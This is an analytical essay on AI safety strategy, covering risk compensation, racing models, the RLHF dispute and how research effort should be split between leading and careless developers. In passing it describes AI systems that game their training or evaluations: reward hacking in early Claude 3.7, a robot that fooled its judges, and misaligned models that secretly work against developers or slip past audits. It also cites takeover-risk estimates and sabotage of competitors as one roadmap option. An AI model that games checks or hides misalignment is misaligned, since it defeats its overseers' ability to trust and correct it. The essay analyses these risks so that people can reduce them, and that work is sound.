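Even if a cheap safety technique spreads and developers leave it on, it may prevent less harm than expected, because a developer who feels safer may release a more capable model or give it more freedom. Taking more risk because a safety measure has reduced the danger is called risk compensation. The classic example in the essay *Notes on risk compensation* is a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

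Suppose a technique halves the risk per unit of deployment, such as a million conversations. If the developer then deploys 50% more, the total risk is 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of what it was, so half of the benefit is gone. If it deploys three times as much, the total risk rises to 150% of what it was. In general, a technique that removes a share r of the risk per unit stops helping once deployment grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r). Weak but easy measures are therefore the easiest to cancel out, since deployment has to grow by a factor of only about 1.4 to offset a technique that removes 30% of the risk, compared with 10 for one that removes 90%.

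The extra deployment also has benefits, which can sometimes justify a rise in total risk. The added risk is much harder to justify when the harm would fall on people who never used the product.

### Why one developer might take more risk

Risk compensation can happen even without competitors. In the essay's simplest model, other people do an amount of safety work S, and a developer then chooses how capable a system to build, C. The chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S). The developer values a disaster at 0 and a safe system at C + u, where u is how much better life without AI would be than a disaster. It chooses C to maximise

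(C + u) × e^(−C/S)

The best choice is C = S − u, or zero if S is smaller than u. The table sets u at 1 and compares a developer that can make its system as capable as it likes with one that can't go beyond C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Chance of disaster | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
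| 10 | 9 | 59% | 3 | 26% |
| 20 | 19 | 61% | 3 | 14% |

With little safety work, the developer builds nothing because the danger is too great. More safety work makes building worthwhile, which raises the chance of disaster. That chance falls only when the developer reaches a limit and has nothing more to gain from taking risks.

Aircraft followed this pattern. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because an airline gains very little from flying recklessly. The essay contrasts this with NASCAR, the American motor racing series, where driving slightly faster can win the race and the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong.

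A developer that bears only part of the harm from an accident will take more risk than is good for everyone else. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but too dangerous for society. Suppose a product would earn $10 million, and an accident would cost society $1 billion, of which the developer would bear $20 million. Deployment is worthwhile for the developer if the chance of an accident is below 50%, but for society only if it is below 1%. A technique that lowers the chance from 60% to 20% therefore makes things worse, because the developer now deploys a product it would otherwise have withheld. If the technique lowered the chance to 0.5%, society as a whole would gain.

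### Trading safety for performance

In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager and four colleagues added competition. In their model, each company chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance available at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if no disaster happens, and a better chance of beating its rivals. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But the companies then choose again, and they can give up some of the extra safety for more performance.

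Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, explains that competition can cancel the technique's whole benefit. For total risk to rise above its old level, the technique must also work at every level of performance, and who wins must depend on performance according to one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks a net increase is highly unlikely in practice. In the invented example, the model gives good reason to worry that risk will end up at 75% or even 100% of its old level, but much less reason to expect 150%.

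The first assumption probably fails for many cheap techniques. A file of refusals that makes a small chatbot safer does little for an agent that manages a company's servers, so having that file shouldn't make a well-informed developer more willing to build such an agent.

Companies may also reach a performance boundary, where any further improvement is prohibitively expensive. They then have nothing to spend extra safety on, and every safety improvement lowers risk. Below that boundary, small improvements may achieve nothing, and total safety may rise only once alignment becomes cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary. (The model leaves out the possibility that safer methods encourage researchers to push the boundary outwards, which would bring back some of the compensation.)

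*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology and finds a similar condition. If the states are holding back from the riskiest versions, making those versions safer does less good than expected and can increase the risk.

### How much safety competitors give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

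Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If it lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

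With five teams, enmity e = 1 and the importance of skill μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 20%, and cutting the number of teams to two instead reduces it to zero. A higher μ also helps, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. If all five teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 67%, because the leading team takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

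Armstrong and colleagues' model has no separate parameter for how much safety slows a team, but one is easy to add. Suppose complete safety reduces a team's speed by k units instead of 1, so that its score is c − k × s. The safety level becomes μ / (k × e × n), so a technique that halves k doubles the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The technique does more good here than one might hope, because teams respond to it by being more careful.

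Now suppose that a technique makes it less dangerous to skimp on precautions without changing their cost. If it removes 20% of the danger at every safety level, the same five teams cut their safety level from 0.4 to 0.15, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 68%. If it removes half of the danger, the teams abandon precautions, but the chance of disaster still falls to 50%. In this example, the technique has to remove more than 40% of the danger to lower the chance of disaster.

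When developers are racing, a technique that lowers the alignment tax by making precautions easier to take is therefore a better bet than one that reduces the harm from skipping them. Ready-made safety data probably makes precautions easier. An outside defence that limits the damage from a careless release is closer to the second kind of technique, though it may still be worth having if the developer wasn't taking precautions anyway.

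Neither kind of technique reduces the reward for finishing first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three racing companies that face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making each company raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance to 54%. A common rule that slows all three lowers it to 4%. These figures illustrate the model rather than estimate the real danger, since the 75% comes from another group's worked example. Gan also holds each company's safety effort fixed, so the model doesn't let a company relax its precautions in response.

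### Did RLHF speed up AI development?

Alignment researchers helped develop RLHF, a method of training on human preferences that DPO later simplified, and companies then used RLHF to make chatbots. Critics say RLHF made these products possible and so sped up the AI race. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, responded to them in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

In the comments on the post, one reader credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. The reader argued that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was an easy way to talk to a model and because people hadn't noticed how much the models had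 improved. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its cause. The commenter guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter replied that the $10 billion was perhaps three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards very capable systems. The commenter also saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race.

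Christiano also thought research on RLHF was worth a small acceleration in AI progress, because researchers learn more about hard alignment problems by building a basic solution and watching it fail, and because several more ambitious methods use the same components as RLHF. He added that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change.

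The evidence on how much RLHF contributed was weak. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on highly rated answers and the next with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, though the versions may have differed in other ways. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which seemed to have had no RLHF and behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable". If so, RLHF mattered a lot commercially. But the claim about Sydney's training was an outsider's guess, and one bad product doesn't prove that training on example conversations could never have worked.

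Later in 2023, Guest and colleagues took the critics' mechanism seriously. They argued that RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, which might bring OpenAI more money to train its next models, and noted that Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. They also thought that alignment research might add little to capabilities overall because so many people were already working on them, and they remained confident that it could be very beneficial with the right precautions. They gave no new estimate of the acceleration, so the figures in this dispute are still guesses. (Christiano had a personal stake in the answer, as he acknowledged by describing his own role.)

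Most of this dispute is about usefulness rather than risk compensation. RLHF could have sped up the race by making a better product, even if it made nobody feel safer. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may also have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models, but nobody in the dispute showed what those companies would have released without it.

A safety technique that improves products is more likely to spread, as preference training probably did for that reason, but it is also more likely to attract money into AI. This conflict is mild for a small measure such as mixing refusals into a fine-tuning dataset, which hardly makes a model more profitable. It would be much more serious for a method that made AI agents reliable enough to do valuable work unsupervised.

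### False reassurance

A developer can fully understand the risks and still choose to take more of them. With false reassurance, the developer instead overestimates what a technique has done and may skip testing as a result.

Suppose a firm's fine-tuned model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and testing would catch four in five such faults. The chance of releasing a faulty model is then 2%. If a cheap technique halves the chance of a fault to 5%, but the firm feels safe enough to skip testing, the chance of releasing a faulty model rises to 5%, even though the technique worked as promised.

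Guest and colleagues describe several ways safety work might give people the wrong impression. Training can produce behaviour that only looks right. In one experiment, a robot trained to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A technique that works well on today's models can also lead people to expect it to work as well on more capable ones. For this reason, Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use RLHF on Sydney, whose bad behaviour drew attention to alignment without causing much harm. Companies might also do safety work mainly to look responsible.

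Guest and colleagues and the others in this debate offer arguments and examples, but no evidence from AI developers that adopting a cheap technique leads them to test less.

Experiments on models show that mixing good examples into flawed data can hide misalignment from a general test, which could mislead a developer. Whoever distributes such a method could reduce this danger by including a suitable test and stating which failures the method doesn't address.

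### How much caution is there to lose?

The main reply to worries about risk compensation is that the least careful developers weren't going to hold back anyway. A comment on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people give up much of what they could achieve out of concern for safety. If the world is already moving as fast as it can, there is no restraint to lose and safety work is simply good. Modeling Cooperation likewise suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, because those companies already push performance to its limit.

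The reply is strongest for people who fine-tune open-weight models. Many don't know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so that risk can't be holding them back. They also can't easily respond to added safety by making the model more capable, since somebody else trained it. They can still give it more to do. For example, a shop whose chatbot only answers questions might let it issue refunds after installing a guard model. This is risk compensation, but the harm would probably be small and fall mostly on the shop and its customers. False reassurance matters little for people who never test their models, though it could affect the few who do.

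Under-resourced laboratories are usually short of chips and staff, so they too are near their performance boundary and can't use a cheap safety technique to build a much more capable model. But some may want to be careful. A laboratory that delays a release because it can't afford proper tests might go ahead after applying a well-known safety technique, or move its only safety researcher to other work. The reply therefore holds for the capability of their models, but less well for their decisions about release and testing.

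Whether cheap safety techniques lead a fast follower to take more risk depends on how careful the company already is. One that plays down the risks and has no real safety team has few precautions to drop. But Z.ai says it gave GLM-5.3 to vetted partners before publishing the weights, and it might shorten that stage next time if it had a safeguard that seemed good enough.

Being behind may itself reduce caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so their caution was conditional. People playing a game may not behave as companies do, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* has a similar result: in a very hostile race, the state that is slightly behind is willing to cut corners. If real followers behave like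 this, they have less caution to lose than the leaders do, and they have the least when the race is close and hostile.

Leading companies have the most room to take more risk in response to a new safety technique, because they have the most testing to cut and the most capable models to release. A cheap technique published for careless developers is also available to these companies. If one of them adopts it and treats it as a reason to release a stronger model sooner, the added risk could offset some of the risk that the technique removes among careless developers.

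## Does work for careless developers take effort away from the leaders?

A researcher who spends a year simplifying a safety technique for small developers can't spend that year auditing the most capable models. How much effort this takes away from the leading developers depends on how often the same work can serve both groups.

### Making safety cheap enough to export

Holden Karnofsky favours an export strategy for Anthropic, in which a leading company does much of the work to simplify safety techniques. This also puts some pressure on competitors that don't adopt the results. He compares the strategy with solar power, which eventually became good enough to compete with coal on its merits after governments subsidised the early research.

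Karnofsky's main example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). He told 80,000 Hours that a company has to put in a lot of effort to make something like this work at all, then even more to make it cheap enough for others to adopt easily. Exporting a technique takes effort away from other work in that second stage, though Anthropic also benefits from a cheaper filter.

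Making a technique cheap isn't enough to get it to other companies. More than a year after Anthropic published the method, there still seemed to be no ready-to-use library of such classifiers, so each company that wanted them had to build its own. At a smaller company, that work may fall to a safety team of only a handful of people.

Other measures are simple from the start. Karnofsky suggests looking through a model's training for cases where it was accidentally rewarded for cheating, lying or seeking power, and removing them. Any company that runs its own reinforcement learning could do this.

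He says that training on human feedback and several related methods have already spread widely, but he acknowledges the argument that they spread because they make products more useful. That argument fits the history of preference training, so the spread of these methods is weak evidence about whether companies would adopt a measure that only makes a model safer.

A company in a race also has to find staff for this work. Karnofsky says that many of Anthropic's best people work there because they want to do safety work, so the work partly makes up for the staff it uses by attracting talent. When Rob Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might eventually absorb all of the company's resources, Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility."

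He hopes a leading company can help in other ways besides exporting techniques. It can attract recruits by being responsible, so competitors have to become more responsible to keep up. It can also study how its models behave and publish what it learns, which helps even if no competitor changes anything.

Karnofsky's stake in Anthropic is again a reason for caution, but outsiders can partly check the strategy by watching which measures other companies adopt. The strategy's main weakness is that it relies on those companies having engineers who can install what Anthropic publishes, so it does much less for someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home.

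### Ten people at a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris imagines a company that talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. They are fairly free to try things but have little influence, so the company must find it easier to let them carry on than to fire them.

Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources and hardly affect anyone else's work, because colleagues will undo anything that gets in their way. But the measures can be as complicated as the ten like, as long as the complexity stays within their own team. Hobbyists, by contrast, can change whatever they like but need every step to be simple. A technique that suits one group may not suit the other, even if both call it "cheap".

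Shlegeris believes that ten worried people inside a careless company could substantially reduce the risk from it if they were thoughtful. He expects many more worried people outside the company, and wants them to produce research that the ten can use. His advice to everyone else depends on how the careless company compares with its competitors.

- If one careless company is clearly ahead, responsible companies behind it should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader can import, rather than on reducing the risk from their own models.
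- If several companies are level and only some are careless, the worried staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing it from causing a catastrophe. They should leave research for everyone's benefit to people at other companies.

The first piece of advice would be hard for a responsible company to follow, because it would have to accept that it is behind and work partly for a rival it distrusts. One commenter on the post found it hard to imagine any company giving way to a leader it considered irresponsible. The commenter also pointed out that companies keep some capabilities private, so a follower may not know how far behind it is.

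### What the critics said

Rohin Shah, drawing on his experience at Google, objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" a safety team can do without making anyone's work harder. He said that even finding out what is going on means bothering other people, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. He conceded that the ten could monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact. This would make a few people's work harder, but the team could offset that by also producing analyses the company wanted.

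Another commenter agreed with Shah. At a company in a hurry, people consider a system finished as soon as it barely works, and anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

Shlegeris accepted that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. But he was thinking mostly of AI systems the company uses internally, which are easier to change than products that customers rely on. He also thought Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most.

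They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris had imagined the team getting 3% of the company's total. Ryan Greenblatt said ten out of a thousand researchers might expect 1%, but he had argued for more because the company would have several reasons to approve some of their projects, such as monitoring internal use or training a model to give forecasts and advice. Shah thought the share would be smaller than 1%, because the team would not need much computing power and the company would value its work less than other researchers'. He suggested about 0.3% for ten typical safety researchers, or 1% for an exceptionally good group.

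This tenfold gap matters less than it seems. If the company has 100,000 chips, 0.3% is 300 chips, which provide about 2.6 million chip-hours a year. That is nearly twice what Olmo 3's 56-day training run used. Shah himself said the team could do useful work with 0.3%. Whether the team could get anything it built into use matters more.

One commenter suggested safety measures that make the main product more useful, for example by catching jailbreaks, so that the ten could offer a benefit in return for the disruption. Others raised problems that no technique can solve. A company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they cause trouble, or it might run its most advanced project with a small trusted group that excludes the ten.

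The evidence in this exchange favors Shah's view of how hard it is to change anything, and monitoring after the fact is the best example of a measure that might succeed despite that difficulty. Outsiders could build most of the monitoring in advance, though someone inside the company would still have to connect it to the company's systems.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt plans for both careful and careless companies, with different plans for different levels of political will. Under Plan C, a responsible company spends its short head start on safety. Plan D is close to Shlegeris's ten people, with a small team trying to get useful safety research out of the company's AI systems. Both plans prepare for a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems do nearly all the work of developing and aligning their successors. Under Plan E, almost nobody at the company is working on the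 problem, and the priority is to build political will.

In October 2025, Greenblatt estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has the most political will, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. By July 2026 he had raised his figure for Plan A to about 19% and kept his figure for Plan D at about 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore reduce the risk by about 26 percentage points instead of 38. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are.

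After weighing how likely and how dangerous each scenario is, Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D. This already splits the effort between a scenario with a responsible leader (Plan C) and one with a careless company (Plan D). He also stressed the role of people inside AI companies. None of his five plans covers hobbyists or small laboratories, so his recommendation doesn't settle how much effort those developers deserve.

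### Plans that assume a responsible leader

Greenblatt has also worked on advice for responsible developers. He co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It describes what the project's members think should happen rather than what they expect.

The alignment roadmap that accompanies it covers Plan C, which is less hopeful. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who call it a very rough draft, assume a company whose leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover. The company is between one and twelve months ahead of its competitors. It should then proceed in four phases:

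1. It prepares until AI systems roughly triple the pace of labour in AI research.
2. It uses those systems for safety research, while guarding against the possibility that they are secretly working against it.
3. When its systems are capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, it stops making them more capable. It spends most of its head start making sure they are aligned and good at safety work.
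4. It hands over to the AI systems, keeping some of the lead so that they can proceed carefully.

Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen say a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. A careless developer couldn't carry out this plan, because it wouldn't spend months of its lead on safety, if it had a lead at all.

Careless developers are still a problem for the company that follows the plan. After the handoff, somebody has to stop competitors from building a dangerous system. If alignment has become easy, the leader can share its methods and expect competitors to use them. Otherwise, the roadmap's options are to outrace the competitors, persuade governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. An easy technique is therefore very useful to the leader too, because it makes sharing methods, the least alarming of these options, possible.

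The roadmap also considers a leader that stops increasing its models' capabilities, lets itself be overtaken, and gives the resulting safety research to whoever is ahead. This is close to Shlegeris's advice for responsible companies that are behind a careless one. Greenblatt and Larsen think it very unlikely that a company would do this, because chief executives will push to stay ahead.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes another plan for the leaders. The essay gives one researcher's opinions but says they have shaped much of the company's safety research. Under the plan, the developer tries to align a model, then checks it in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal activity and testing its behaviour with hostile prompts. If a check finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The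 developer keeps monitoring the model after release.

The plan depends on having enough checks. The essay predicts that about half a dozen will be enough for early human-level systems, if the developer builds each one to the standard of a substantial production project. With only two or three, a few unlucky rounds could let a misaligned model through.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each check misses a misaligned model with probability m, that there are k independent checks, and that the developer tries n times, producing a misaligned model each time. The chance that at least one of these models passes every check is

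1 − (1 − mᵏ)ⁿ

If m is 20%, the chance that a misaligned model passes every check at least once in ten attempts is about 0.06% with six checks and 34% with two. If a hurried developer runs the two checks badly, so that each misses half of the misaligned models, the chance rises to 94%. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, so all three figures are probably too low. A small laboratory that copied a third of the plan would get far less than a third of the protection, and might still believe it had tested its model thoroughly.

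Other developers can still benefit from the plan. Anthropic wants to publish what it learns each time a check finds a problem, so others can avoid the same mistake. For instance, when it found signs of reward hacking in early versions of Claude 3.7, it partly fixed the problem by adjusting its usual fine-tuning methods. Another company could remove a faulty training task from its own data without building the checks that found it.

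Improving the worst developers could also help the best ones by giving them more time to be careful. The essay says it makes sense for a developer to investigate more warning signs, and more deeply, when it knows that others aren't already taking much greater risks.

Shlegeris's own organisation, Redwood Research, is known for techniques that need few resources, but it has not chosen to work only on careless companies. Its *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a plan for a responsible developer, an imaginary company called Magma whose only aim is to minimise extreme risks. The plan doesn't apply directly to governments, nonprofits or outside researchers.

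### Would enforcement do more than cheaper methods?

Some people who campaign for AI regulation think that both kinds of technical work miss the main problem. In their view, companies already have many good measures and don't use them, so effort should go into political will and enforcement. (Some of these campaigners run advocacy groups and would benefit if funders agreed.)

There is good evidence for the first half of this claim. SaferAI calculated that a company could score nearly three times the median just by adopting the best commitments its peers had already made. Shlegeris has said that about 40 known measures, none of which seems especially hard, might remove much of the problem. He has also become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to use.

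Greenblatt's estimates allow a rough comparison. If there is a 50% chance of ending up in Plan D, a technique that removes a tenth of the 45% risk in that scenario reduces overall risk by 2.25 percentage points (0.5 × 0.1 × 45). A political campaign that moves ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A reduces overall risk by 2.6 points on his later figures, or 3.8 on his earlier ones. The results are close enough that the choice depends on which is easier to achieve, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

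Companies may leave known measures unused because of their cost as well as out of indifference. A cheap method is easier to mandate because companies have a weaker case that complying would ruin them. Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, but he thinks companies can help prepare for it. He helped develop the idea of company safety frameworks, originally called responsible scaling policies, which were partly meant to give regulators a working example. He says most existing or likely AI safety regulation borrows heavily from them.

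He adds that when Anthropic adopted its policy, its security team said it couldn't comply without more staff, and was given more. A rule can therefore make a company pay for measures that posed no technical difficulty.

Low cost is not enough by itself. Screening synthetic DNA orders is relatively cheap, has had support for years and appears in the US government's AI Action Plan, but by mid-2026 the United States still did not require it. Campaigners are right that someone also has to do the political work.

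Enforcement also changes which techniques are best. In the earlier invented example, the weak but easy Method B did three times as much good among careless developers as the strong but fiddly Method A, mainly because so few of them adopted A. Suppose a law makes everyone adopt one of them, with no change in fidelity:

- Method A: 80% × 100% × 50% = 40%
- Method B: 30% × 100% × 90% = 27%

With the law, A is clearly better. But a company that complies only because it has to may do the work badly, and if fidelity for A falls below about 34%, B is better again. A technique worth mandating should still work when a reluctant company does the minimum, and an inspector should be able to tell whether the company has done it.

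Openness could make such inspections much easier. According to the essay *Total research transparency would be nice*, if companies published their research, outsiders could see whether they were following an agreed practice. Researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to look. Research transparency is also one of the four principles of the US–China deal that Daniel Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Publishing safety research also lets followers copy it, though they could copy any published work that makes models more capable too.

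Enforcement can do the most with fast followers that have the means to be careful but see no reason to be. It can do very little about fine-tuners, most of whom existing laws don't cover. Making a safety technique the default in a software library is more realistic than inspections as a way to get fine-tuners to adopt it.

### When the two aims compete

Work for careless developers competes with work for the leaders when the same people could do either and no single technique serves both. Sorting techniques by who can use them shows where this happens.

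| Who benefits | Methods | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both leaders and careless developers | Removing training tasks that reward cheating; filtering pre-training data; classifiers against jailbreaks; monitoring internal use after the fact; shared test sets | The same idea works at any scale, though somebody may have to simplify or package it |
| Only leaders can run them | Half a dozen production-grade audits; studying unreleased models; pausing near a dangerous threshold; preparing for a handoff | They need the most capable models, a large staff or a head start |
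| Mostly careless developers | Safety data mixed in by default; automatic refusal tests in fine-tuning software; repairs for models that have lost their refusals | They correct mistakes that a leader's own staff should already catch |

(The boundaries aren't exact. A leader that lets customers fine-tune its models on its servers also needs the methods in the last row.)

When a safety method is useful to both leading and careless developers, work for the careless ones takes effort away from the leaders mostly at the final stage. Once a company has a classifier that works on its own systems, it can either spend more time making the classifier easy for others to install or start on the next problem. Making it easy to install usually requires software engineers more than alignment experts, so the company may lose little if it can hire them. Filtered datasets and test sets are even easier to share,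 because the developer has to make them only once.

The conflict is sharper for a researcher who could invent something new for either group. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, one reader argued that safety techniques count only if companies deploy them in time. Another replied that alignment plans differ so much in how useful they could be that the best one to work on may be one that would help in only a minority of possible futures. If everyone dropped ideas that a small, hurried team couldn't use, nobody would build the half-dozen audits, or an alignment method expensive enough to need a government's support.

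That is a good reason not to judge all safety research by how well careless developers could apply it. But it doesn't mean everyone should work on techniques for the leaders, because each additional person working on the same problem usually achieves less than the one before.

Suppose there are 100 researchers. If x of them work on the leaders, they reduce total risk by 0.8√x percentage points, and if y of them work on careless developers, they reduce it by 0.4√y points. (The square roots represent diminishing returns, so four times as many people achieve twice as much.) A team working on the leaders therefore reduces risk by twice as much as a team of the same size working on careless developers.

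| Researchers on leaders | Researchers on careless developers | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 8.0 points |
| 95 | 5 | 8.7 points |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 points |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 points |
| 0 | 100 | 4.0 points |

When work on the leaders is twice as productive, the best split is 80% of researchers on the leaders and 20% on careless developers. Moving one more person in either direction from there gains nothing. In general, if the square roots are multiplied by a and b, the best ratio of researchers is a² to b².

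The first five people working on careless developers add 0.7 points, while the next fifteen add less than 0.3. The exact split therefore matters much less than having at least a few people working on each group. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers do each kind of work today, so it is hard to say which is closer to having almost none.

The values of *a* and *b* also depend on where the risk comes from. Someone who expects a risky leader that can later defend everyone else would set *a* much higher than *b*, while someone who expects a careful leader and dangerous followers might set *b* higher.

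Some work doesn't have diminishing returns at first. Two badly run audits may be almost useless while six good ones may be very effective, so the first few people on an audit team achieve little until more join them. The argument for splitting effort applies to the field as a whole, but a single organisation with ten researchers should usually choose one problem and do it properly.

### Who should do which work

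Only the leading companies can audit their unreleased models, and their staff already know how those models fail, so it makes sense for them to put most of their researchers on those problems. They could help careless developers with little extra work by publishing the code, data and settings behind methods that worked, along with a description of what went wrong on the way. Another team would otherwise have to rediscover these details and would probably get some wrong.

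Academics' lack of access to the leading models seriously limits their research on the leaders but hardly affects their research on fine-tuning, because the developers they want to help use open-weight models that universities can also download. Academics are also well placed to test other people's methods, and the disappointing results from independent tests of durability show how much this is needed. But universities tend to reward new methods more than repeating tests or maintaining a software library, so this work may need separate funding.

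Outside researchers can give worried staff at a careless company techniques more easily than evidence of danger. A commenter on Shlegeris's post warned that an irresponsible company might stop its staff from doing research on the danger or publishing the evidence, and might distrust research from elsewhere. The company may be more likely to believe a government institute or a nonprofit than a competitor. Karnofsky makes a similar point about policy, where nonprofits seem more neutral than companies, though politicians also want to hear from companies about the effects on business.

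Only governments can compel a company that sees no problem to act. They could also pay for shared tests and datasets, which benefit many developers but which no single company has much reason to fund. Governments are less suited to maintaining code that has to change every few weeks when new models come out.

A careless developer won't pay for a safety default it has never heard of, and a leading company gains little from improving a free library that mostly serves other people's models. A funder could instead pay a few engineers to build such a default into one popular fine-tuning library, and pay an independent team to run the trial that would show whether it works. Few of these people would otherwise be auditing a frontier model.
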